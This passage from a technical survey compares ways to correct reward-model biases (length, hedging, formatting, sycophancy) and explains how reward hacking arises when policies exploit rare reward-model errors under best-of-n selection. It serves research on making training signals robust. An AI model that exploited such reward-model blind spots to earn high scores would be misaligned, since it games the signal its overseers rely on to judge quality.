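Liu and colleagues also tested whether HARVE only removes a general preference for elaborate writing. They estimated a style direction by comparing the longest and shortest quarters of the gold answers, and found an average cosine of 0.40 between it and the hacking directions. Removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on the target patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the non-style part of each hacking direction raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. Style is therefore only part of what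 HARVE removes. The researchers infer that the two components interact, but accuracy is a poor test of this because it changes only when a score gap crosses zero. Two edits that are each too small to reverse a ranking may reverse it together.

Edits vary widely in how much of the reward head they remove. If the cosine between the bias direction and the head is 0.24, removing the direction removes about 6% of the head's squared length. For one pattern in the smaller InternLM2 model, the cosine is nearly 0.7, so the edit removes almost half. An edit that large is unlikely to affect only one narrow error. On RM-Bench, the edited model gained 12 points on code but lost more than four on chat and more than five on one of the two safety sets.

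Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of the edited models or use one for best-of-n selection, as they acknowledge.

### Pairs that hold correctness fixed

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., ICML 2026) uses the same projection but builds its pairs differently. To find a length direction, it compares a long correct answer with a short correct answer to the same question. Both answers are correct, so the direction should mostly exclude correctness. The paper calls the method mechanistic reward shaping and sets α to 1 in all but one experiment.

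The researchers used problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 100 solutions to each problem, from which the researchers sampled one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then rewrote the correct solution at greater length, averaging 477 words. Each problem therefore has a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer of ordinary length. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one, before and after the edit.

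| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Verbose correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, a model from 2023, has the familiar bias toward long answers. The four newer models have the opposite bias. When the correct answer is long, they more often prefer a shorter wrong one, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy drops by 25 points. A test made only of long wrong answers can't detect this overcorrection.

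Fein and colleagues attribute it to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models with and without the curation. Some of the drop may also be legitimate, since an 8-billion-parameter model that triples the length of a solution may introduce mistakes.

The edit largely repaired three of the four newer models but barely changed Skywork-Llama-8B, whose small gain wasn't statistically significant. The same procedure worked for both kinds of bias because, at α = 1, it sets the overlap between the head and the length direction to zero, whatever its sign, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance whether the model rewards or penalizes length.

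DeBERTa's results also show that removing a bias can achieve little. Its accuracy is now almost the same for both lengths, as it should be, but below 50%. The model could never tell right from wrong solutions to these problems, and its earlier accuracy of 83.7% came from preferring the longer text.

### Hedged answers and the choice of strength

Fein and colleagues found an uncertainty direction by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer without changing anything else. Before they removed this direction, hedging the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy at scoring it above a direct wrong answer by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the average drop was close to zero.

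The edited models still often preferred a direct answer to a hedged one, but how often now depended on whether they could identify the correct answer. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Qwen-8B had preferred the direct version of a correct answer almost every time. After the edit, it did so 70% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 50% of the time when it couldn't. This is better than a general preference for hedged answers, which a careless correction could easily produce.

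In a related experiment, the researchers varied α. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers, noted which version each reward model scored highest, and measured the correlation between this choice and whether the model could identify the correct answer. A correlation of 1 would be ideal, and 0 means the choice carries no information.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
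|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The best strength differs between models, and full removal does more harm than good in two of them. At a strength of 1.5, the correlation nearly disappears in all four newer models. This shows that a strength above 1 can destroy useful information, and that developers need to measure this for each model. It doesn't prove that HARVE's higher values of α do similar damage, because HARVE removes different directions.

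Position bias was harder to remove. All five models gave different scores to a correct answer depending on where it appeared in a list of options. The edit greatly reduced these differences for DeBERTa on several tests but had little effect on some of the newer models.

### General accuracy and best-of-64

Fein and colleagues checked for side effects with RewardBench 2, a successor to the general test RewardBench. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both after the length edit alone and after several edits together. For individual models, the effect of the length edit ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.2. The researchers conclude that the edits do no significant harm, meaning that the loss is reliably smaller than five points. That margin is generous, since it equals the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so the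 measured average loss of 0.8 points is more reassuring than the formal test.

After the correction, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A successful correction could well have caused that rise, because AllenAI-Llama-8B had been scoring long answers too low, and longer answers on this benchmark may be better. The correlation alone therefore can't show whether the bias was removed.

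In a further test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems not used to find the direction, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. With the direction removed, the average share of correct selections rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Nearly all of this gain comes from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four reward models changed by more than 0.2 points. Their scores had hardly correlated with length among the 64 solutions, so the edit had little to correct. The triplets had shown a clear penalty for long answers, but they contained deliberately padded solutions, which the small language model may rarely write.

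On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the researchers had a judge compare the answers picked by the edited and original models, and statistically adjusted the results for length. The edited models won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The pairs used for this edit were weaker because they contrasted the longest and shortest of 64 sampled answers without holding quality fixed. If AllenAI-Llama-8B's longer answers were also better or worse on average, the edit would have removed some of its ability to score quality as well.

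### Why sycophancy resisted the method

The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is …" to a question and measured how often a reward model gave its highest score to the answer the user had suggested. They compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that didn't to find a direction, then removed that direction.

The model should not follow a user's wrong suggestion when it can identify the right answer by itself, but following a correct suggestion helps when the model would otherwise choose wrongly. The table gives three of the 20 combinations of reward model and test.

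| Reward model and test | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

In the first two rows, the edit reduced wrong agreement, but it reduced right agreement much more. In the third row, wrong agreement rose and right agreement fell. Right agreement fell in 18 of the 20 combinations.

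The direction represents agreement in general, but only agreement with false claims is an error. Removing it therefore stops the reward model from using what the user said, including information that would have helped.

Fein and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the hidden states and measured how often it ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 50% is guessing. In the four newer models, it did so at least 99.6% of the time for verbose and concise answers. After they removed one direction, this fell to between 51% and 77%, so a single direction held most of the information about length, though not all of it in the smallest model. For right and wrong agreement, the figure was between 49% and 77% before any removal. The hidden states hardly separated the two kinds along a line, so there was no suitable direction to remove.

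Fein and colleagues also consider a reward model's preference for the writing style of particular language models too complex for this method. They suggest that unwanted features often correlate with quality and with each other, so removing one may only shift the bias to another.

A developer can run this linear test before trying a correction. If good and bad uses of a feature overlap in the hidden states, as they did here, removing the feature's direction will probably harm the good uses too.

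### Edits to earlier layers

Other methods edit the model at earlier layers. These edits pass through the remaining layers before reaching the reward head, so they are not equivalent to changing w.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as the asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted version, set the ten best matches to zero and converted the list back into a hidden state.

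Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on the hard comparisons. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy ones, where the right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one, and by 1.0 point where the styles match. A weaker style bias should produce this pattern. The average gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 42 to 30 points, so most of the style bias remained. Part of what remained may be a preference for length, which the edit didn't target.

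As a comparison, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers directly from the hidden states. On one Skywork model, this raised hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5% but cut easy accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8%. This would have looked like the better correction on the hard comparisons alone, which are the part of RM-Bench used to evaluate HARVE.

Sun and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that sparse features are a prerequisite for effective debiasing. They subtracted the same vector from every answer, whether or not it had any formatting, whereas removing a direction, as HARVE and mechanistic reward shaping do, subtracts only as much of that direction as each hidden state contains. In the last layer, subtracting a fixed vector would lower every score by the same amount and change no rankings.

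The neuron-level method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026) needs no contrasting pairs. It finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with a measurable feature, such as length or the number of exclamation marks, across 500 examples from RewardBench. It then fixes those neurons at their median values, so they no longer vary between answers. The researchers used the same 500 examples to choose how many neurons to fix for each of five biases. They fixed 1.7% of the neurons in a small GRM model and 0.085% in FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1.

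Accuracy changed little. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, GRM rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. Scores on the easy comparisons changed by about half a point, which the researchers present as an advantage over length corrections that lower them. But because the hard scores also changed little, the edit hardly changed the bias.

The researchers did train policies, using the reward models to label answers to 60,000 prompts and then training Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on the labels. With GRM as the labeller, the edit raised the Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9%, but a simple length penalty raised it to 44.5%. With GRM and Gemma, both the unadjusted win rate and the score on MT-Bench, another test of chat quality, fell slightly, although the paper says that its method consistently improved alignment without trade-offs.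 The policies' answers stayed about as long as before, so the gains probably didn't come from making them less wordy.

### How many pairs a direction needs

A direction estimated from a few pairs is partly noise. Each difference between two hidden states combines the shift that the feature causes with the effects of everything else that happens to vary, such as topic and wording. Averaging over n pairs keeps the common shift and divides the variance of the noise by n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, what remains of the noise is almost perpendicular to the true direction, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly

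cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + s/n),

where s is the variance of the noise in a single pair divided by the squared length of the true shift.

The following table assumes s = 20, an illustrative value not measured from any of these reward models. The last column gives the share of the bias that an edit with α = 1 removes. This share is the square of the cosine if the noise doesn't overlap with the reward head.

| Pairs | Cosine with the true direction | Share of the bias removed |
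|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 80 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 500 | 0.98 | 96% |

With eight pairs, most of the bias would remain after a removal meant to be complete. HARVE estimates each direction from about nine fooled pairs, so its high values of α may partly compensate for noise. If a noisy direction captures only 80% of the bias, an α of 1.25 removes all of it without creating a penalty. This explanation is more favourable than the alternative, that the extra strength reverses the preference. Testing on pairs in which the better answer has the feature would show which is happening.

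Sun and colleagues measured the effect of sample size for SteerRM on one Skywork model:

| Pairs | Change on hard comparisons | Change in overall RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
| 100 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| 500 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| 1,000 | +6.8 | +0.5 |

SteerRM's gain on hard comparisons was more than six times as large with 500 pairs as with 100, although the SteerRM paper describes the results from 100 pairs onwards as comparable. With 50 pairs, the edit did more harm than good, and only three of its ten features matched those found with 500 pairs. A different draw of 50 pairs might have given better or worse results. SteerRM picks ten features out of more than a million, so it may need more data than a method that averages hidden states.

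Adding more pairs reduces only the random part of the error. If every hacked answer is also less accurate than its gold counterpart, the average difference includes that loss of accuracy however many pairs there are. Pairs with the same content avoid this problem. They are easy to produce for formatting, because a language model can write hundreds and a program can check that only the markup differs. They are much harder to produce for invented court cases, because an invented case itself makes an answer worse.

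## Fine-tuning a reward model on a small set of corrective pairs

Fine-tuning continues a reward model's training on a small set of corrective pairs, usually with the original loss. It can change every layer of the model, and the loss determines what changes, whereas HARVE changes one vector by a fixed formula.

### What one corrective pair does

Let m be the margin, r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r), by which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. With the loss −log σ(m), one gradient step changes the model's parameters θ by

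Δθ = η · σ(−m) · ∇[r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)].

The learning rate η sets the overall step size, and the gradient ∇ is the direction that widens the margin fastest. The factor σ(−m) scales each pair's update. It is 0.88 for a pair the model misranks by two points, 0.5 for a tie, and 0.02 for a pair it ranks correctly by four points. If their gradients are about the same size, one pair misranked by two points has as much influence on the update as 49 pairs ranked correctly by four points.

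This is why a few dozen examples can affect a model trained on tens of thousands, but it also makes labelling errors harmful. If the model correctly scores one answer four points above the other and the label wrongly favours the lower-scored answer, the margin is −4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.98. A correct label on a pair the model gets wrong by four points would get the same weight, so a handful of bad labels can outweigh many good ones.

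If the developer trains only the reward head, the step becomes

w_new = w + η · σ(−m) · (h_c − h_r),

where h_c and h_r are the hidden states of the two answers. HARVE also moves the head along the average difference between correct and faulty answers in the fooled pairs. For a single bias, then, the two methods push the head along nearly the same line. HARVE counts every fooled pair equally and lets the developer set the distance with α, while in fine-tuning the distance depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Both inherit the problem that this difference mixes lost quality with the unwanted feature.

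Most fine-tuning changes earlier layers as well as the reward head. This could help with a bias like sycophancy, where the hidden states barely separate good agreement from bad. Training can make that distinction clearer, while a head edit can only use what the hidden states already contain. Changing earlier layers also creates more ways to damage judgements that were fine before.

### Protecting the other judgements

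In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on BeaverTails, a dataset of preferences about safety. The model ranked 68.75% of ordinary test pairs correctly. After they fine-tuned it on corrective pairs alone, accuracy fell to 51.51%, close to guessing. Adding a penalty for changes to the hidden states raised accuracy only to 52.32%.

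The usual protection is to mix in general pairs, which are ordinary preference pairs unrelated to the bias. At first they barely affect the correction, since a general pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of four points has a weight of only 0.02. If the correction lowers that margin to −1, the pair's weight rises to 0.73 and it starts to push the model back toward the correct ranking.

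When Pathmanathan and Huang instead retrained the model from scratch on the original data plus the corrective pairs, accuracy was 67.01%. With 512 test pairs, the remaining loss of 1.7 points could be due to chance. Because this model was both trained on general pairs and retrained from scratch, the comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning the existing model on a mixture of general and corrective pairs would have been enough.

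The fine-tuning baselines that Liu and colleagues ran for HARVE suggest that a mixture often suffices if it contains enough general data. They fine-tuned each reward model on RewardHackBench's roughly 160 training pairs, adding either three or five general pairs for each one. Before fine-tuning, RM-Mistral-7B correctly ranked 71.5% of the "style over substance" pairs, none of which appeared in training. This fell to 64.8% with the 3:1 mixture but rose to 76.2% with the 5:1 mixture.

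### Comparisons with steering and head edits

The table shows accuracy on the patterns that HARVE targeted in each model.

| Reward model | Original | Fine-tuned, 3:1 | Fine-tuned, 5:1 | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 53.2% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 85.5% |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 58.9% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 78.9% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 46.5% | 50.6% | 54.3% | 82.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 75.1% | 76.2% | 76.9% | 92.4% |
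| RM-Mistral (7B) | 67.9% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 71.5% | 87.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 65.9% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 84.4% |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 73.2% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 88.4% |

HARVE outperforms fine-tuning in every row, but the fine-tuning runs may not have been as good as they could have been. Some of them barely changed the model. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 scored 97.54% and 79.19% on the two safety sets before fine-tuning, and the same after fine-tuning with either mixture. Going from three general pairs to five should dilute the correction, yet accuracy on the target patterns rose in seven of the eight models and stayed level in the other. This could be because the extra pairs made the run longer, if the number of passes through the data was the same, or because the general pairs themselves helped.

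Liu and colleagues state that they used their development set only to choose HARVE's strength, so they apparently did no equivalent tuning for the fine-tuning runs. HARVE also concentrated on the three or four patterns where each model was weakest, while the fine-tuning data came from the whole training set. Comparing the methods by accuracy on those patterns therefore favours HARVE.

On the two models that fine-tuning did change, it and HARVE performed almost equally over all 13 patterns. The category results imply that RM-Mistral ranked 776 of 967 pairs correctly after 5:1 fine-tuning and 778 after HARVE, while FsfairX ranked 757 and 762 correctly. HARVE did better on its target patterns and fine-tuning did better on the rest. On the smallest Skywork model, HARVE keeps a large lead, with 771 pairs against 684. These results show that HARVE fixes the target patterns quickly and reliably,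 but they are weak evidence that fine-tuning on the same pairs can't do so.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* makes a similar comparison using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W_new = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000. Training fewer numbers saves memory and limits the changes the correction can make, which may reduce overfitting.

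With 130 examples, rank-16 LoRA reached 73.6% on RewardBench, compared with 77.2% for steering the attention heads. The same model's written verdicts scored 72.0% without any examples, so LoRA gained only 1.6 points. Steering's 3.6-point lead is over a single LoRA configuration and could disappear with better settings, because a learning rate or number of steps that suits thousands of examples can suit 130 badly. Neither score measures how well a method overrides a bias.

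### Injecting a discovered bias into rejected answers

He and colleagues ran a better test of LoRA on biases. They used the corrective pairs described earlier, in which GPT-4o had added a suspected bias to the rejected answer, with 811 pairs for FsfairX, 775 for RM-Mistral and 528 for a small Skywork model. They mixed these with equal numbers of general pairs and trained rank-16 LoRA corrections to part of the attention layers for three passes through the data.

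Their most useful decision was to fine-tune a second copy of each model as a control, using the same amount of data, all of it general.

| Reward model | Training data | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8B) | None | 70.2% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| | General pairs | 74.8% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| | Half corrective pairs | 77.8% | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | None | 70.2% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
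| | General pairs | 76.2% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| | Half corrective pairs | 78.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (1.7B) | None | 76.9% | 75.8% | 70.7% |
| | General pairs | 77.6% | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| | Half corrective pairs | 78.0% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

On RewardHackBench, general pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of each gain. RM-Mistral improved by 8.5 points, but only 2.5 of those came from replacing general pairs with corrective ones. Without the control, the whole improvement would have looked like the result of correcting biases. The general pairs came from a Skywork preference dataset released after the two older models, so those models may have improved simply because the data was better. The third model, which comes from the Skywork project, hardly improved.

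The corrective pairs helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral beyond the control. JudgeBiasBench is the fairer test of a bias correction because its pairs differ mainly in surface features. General ability, measured by JudgeBench, changed by less than two points in every case, whereas it collapsed in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments without general pairs.

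None of the corrective pairs came from RewardHackBench, unlike those used by HARVE and its baselines, so the gains on that benchmark didn't depend on training examples from the same source. But He and colleagues kept only pairs in which the rejected answer had the favoured feature and the chosen one lacked it. Both bias benchmarks are also one-sided, so together these results can't rule out overcorrection.

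### Using the reward model to find its own failures

RewardExplainer needs a description of the bias before it can generate pairs. REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang's method, uses the reward model's scores to guide a language model towards answers that the reward model gets wrong, so it doesn't need a description.

To produce a good answer with a low score, REFORM uses a policy trained to follow the preferences in the dataset. At each step, it chooses among the policy's five most likely next tokens, picking one that keeps the reward low while the text remains reasonably fluent. To produce a bad answer with a high score, it uses a policy trained on the same dataset with the labels reversed, and picks tokens that raise the reward. Each answer is labelled good or bad according to which policy generated it, so nobody has to annotate the answers.

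In one example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. Both answers in the dataset help with the attack, and the reward model scored them 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM found a refusal that scored −1.21, which is a serious error for a model meant to reward harmless answers. The refusal is also full of misspellings and random capitals, so it's unclear how much each factor lowered the score. The pair made from this refusal and the lower-scoring harmful answer has a margin of −3.29 and a weight of 0.96, so training on it pushes the reward model strongly towards favouring refusals, and also towards tolerating garbled text.

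Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, citing earlier evidence that these pairs most influence what a reward model learns. They then added the failures they found to the original data and retrained the model. This added 4,253 pairs to a dataset of 42,537 about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 7,390 to BeaverTails. Each number is almost exactly a tenth of the dataset, or two new answers for every selected pair. The method is supposed to discard answers that don't fool the reward model, so either nearly all of the answers fooled it or the published counts include answers that should have been discarded.

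To test the retrained reward models in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model alter the better answers in test pairs by padding them, capitalising or repeating harmful words, or misspelling them. The retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals on average, though not for every kind of change. In the workshop version, they put the average improvement in robustness at 35% to 45%. They also used the retrained models to select and train policies, whose answers were about as harmless as before or slightly more so.

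REFORM's corrections therefore need no new human labels, but they need thousands of machine-written pairs, two additional policies and a full retraining run. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the method finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them.

### Reweighting the original training data

*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) changes the weight of each existing training pair and retrains the reward model, without adding any new pairs.

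To choose the weights, the method estimates how each training pair affects the bias. A susceptibility is the rate at which some measure of the model's behaviour would change if training put slightly more weight on one pair. Retraining once for each of 74,508 pairs would be impossible, so the researchers estimated all the susceptibilities from a single trained model. They added random disturbances to its parameters to sample many nearby models that still fit the training data, and recorded how the losses varied together. The susceptibility of a behaviour φ to training pair j is

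χ_j(φ) = −Cov[φ, ℓ_j − L],

where ℓ_j is the loss on pair j, L is the average training loss, and Cov is the covariance across the sampled models. Here φ is the loss on one group of comparisons in RM-Bench. If models that do well on pair j also tend to do well on the hard comparisons, the susceptibility is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on hard comparisons.

The researchers then set a target of higher loss on the easy comparisons, where style points to the right answer, and lower loss on the hard ones. Inverting the matrix of susceptibilities gives the smallest set of weight changes that should achieve this if the model responds linearly. The changes they used were too large for that assumption. They acknowledge that the theory gives only the direction of the changes, and that only their experiments show this direction is useful for changes this large.

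The results for a reward model with 9 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, one for each level of difficulty, the gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17, and on chat questions it disappeared. But the style bias reversed on harmless requests where the wrong response was a refusal. Accuracy on easy comparisons there fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, while accuracy on hard ones rose from 74.9% to 89.1%.

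Using the weights, the researchers traced much of the 44-point drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, apparently because they favour long answers. But they also teach the model not to refuse harmless requests. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank to 13 points, with no loss on the hard comparisons. Few other methods let a developer trace a side effect to specific examples and then test the explanation.

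Using 15 targets, one for each combination of subject and difficulty, also avoided most of the problem, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. It gave 18% of the pairs negative weights, compared with 5% for three targets. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs with negative weights, so the model trained on the opposite of the original label for more than 13,000 pairs. That may reduce a style bias, but many of the original labels were presumably correct.

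The gains are likely overstated because the researchers used RM-Bench both to compute the weights and to test the result. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model transferred to others in the same family, adding 16.0 points on hard comparisons for a smaller model and 13.6 for a larger one. For a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

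Patterning also isn't a few-shot method. It needs no new preference pairs, but it needs a whole crossed benchmark to define the bias, about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs to estimate the susceptibilities, and a full retraining run for each correction.

### Adapting to the policy's new answers

The methods so far correct errors on a fixed set of prompts and answers. MetaRM, which Shihan Dou and colleagues presented at AAAI 2025, addresses drift during policy training, as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model has seen.

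MetaRM takes unlabelled answers from the current policy and temporarily changes the reward model's weights so that its scores for different answers to the same prompt spread further apart. It then computes the gradient of the usual loss on the original labelled pairs at these temporary weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This is meant to help the reward model distinguish between the new answers while keeping its old preferences.

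MetaRM needs no new labels, but this limits its use for correcting a bias, because spreading the scores apart doesn't determine which answer should score higher. A reward model that overrates length could spread the new answers' scores by length, and training on the original pairs wouldn't prevent this, since the model learned that preference from them. MetaRM could complement corrective pairs, but it can't replace them.

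### Retraining only the last layer

One reason to hope that small corrective sets can work comes from earlier research on classifiers. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied networks trained on several tasks, including telling water birds from land birds. In the training photographs, water birds mostly appear in front of water, so the network uses the background and often misclassifies a water bird on land. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set in which each kind of bird appears equally often with each background, removed much of this reliance. The network had already learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

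A scalar reward model has the same structure, with a linear head on top of a large network. The analogy seems to hold for length. In the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, the hidden states separate verbose from concise answers almost perfectly, so a new head could in principle ignore length and still use the other features.

The analogy fails for sycophancy because the hidden states don't contain the distinction a linear head would need. The analogy also depends on the retraining set being balanced. The bird photographs include water birds on land and land birds on water, and the equivalent for a reward model would be crossed pairs. One-sided corrective sets like those of He and colleagues are more like retraining the bird classifier only on photographs with misleading backgrounds, which could teach it to associate water with land birds and land with water birds.

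A reward head with 4,096 weights can almost always rank 80 training pairs perfectly, and it can do so in infinitely many ways, most of which don't address the bias. The developer therefore has to keep the new head close to the old one and test it on pairs it wasn't trained on. Length and caveats also sometimes make an answer better, whereas the background of an image never makes a bird a water bird. The right weight for length and caveats may therefore be small but not zero, and a balanced set pushes it to zero only if the developer builds the set that way.

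### Methods side by side

The table also includes the methods from the previous two sections.

| Method | Labels needed | Access needed | What changes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 8 pairs | Text only | The prompt | PreferenceHack |
| Activation RM | Up to 80 pairs per bias | Activations | Outputs of some attention heads | PreferenceHack, RewardBench |
| HARVE | About 20 pairs per pattern, plus 79 for tuning | Hidden states and reward head | Reward head | RewardHackBench, hard part of RM-Bench |
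| Mechanistic reward shaping | Pairs of equally correct answers | Hidden states and reward head | Score along the bias direction | Crossed pairs, RewardBench 2, best-of-64 |
| SteerRM | 500 machine-written pairs | Activations and a sparse autoencoder | Features in an earlier layer | All of RM-Bench |
| Debiasing by He and colleagues | 528 to 811 machine-written pairs, plus as many general pairs | Model weights | Attention layers, through LoRA | RewardHackBench, JudgeBiasBench, JudgeBench |
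| REFORM | 4,253 or 7,390 machine-written pairs | Weights, training data and two policies | The whole model, through retraining | Altered answers, ordinary pairs, trained policies |
| *Patterning in Practice* | No new pairs, but all of RM-Bench to set the target | Weights and training data | Weights of training pairs, then the whole model | All of RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| MetaRM | None beyond the original pairs | Weights, training data and current policy | The whole model | Trained policies |
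| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Last layer and its inputs | Last layer | Classifiers, not reward models |

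## How well pairwise accuracy predicts the trained policy

Suppose that 1% of a policy's answers contain an unknown exploit. These are the policy's worst answers, but the reward model scores them highest. It ranks all other answers correctly, so on random pairs of the policy's answers it fails only when exactly one answer contains the exploit. This happens in about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), so the reward model's accuracy is about 98%.

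Best-of-n, however, returns an exploit whenever at least one of the n samples contains one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 47% for 64 samples and 92% for 256.

A second reward model could always score an answer from the better half above one from the worse half, but rank answers at random within each half. Its accuracy would be only 75%. The table compares the percentiles of the answers that the two models select, where the best possible answer is at the 100th percentile and a random answer averages the 50th.

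| Samples (n) | Chance that the 98% model picks an exploit | Average percentile, 98% model | Average percentile, 75% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 77 | 72 |
| 16 | 15% | 80 | 75 |
| 64 | 47% | 52 | 75 |
| 256 | 92% | 8 | 75 |

With 16 samples, the more accurate model still selects better answers than the cruder one. With 256, it selects some of the worst answers available, while the cruder model does as well as before. Accuracy is averaged over random pairs, few of which include one of the highest-scoring answers, but optimisation selects those answers.

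A test on 920 random pairs would contain about 18 failures caused by the exploit, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary errors. If the test answers came from another language model that never writes the exploit, the test would contain none of these failures.

### When errors are scattered

Accuracy is much more informative if a reward model's errors are random noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a model whose score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Their equations imply a simple relation between accuracy A and the share of any increase in score that reflects better quality:

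real share = cos²(π(1 − A)).

About 10% of a gain in score is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and nearly all at 98%. The exploit example also has an accuracy of 98%, but its errors all favour the same few answers, so selecting for high scores picks those answers disproportionately often.

To see how accuracy relates to policies in practice, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. Llama-3-instruct-8B was the starting policy. They optimised it with best-of-n and with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty for drift. For each substitute, they calculated

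(Q_substitute − Q_start) / (Q_true − Q_start),

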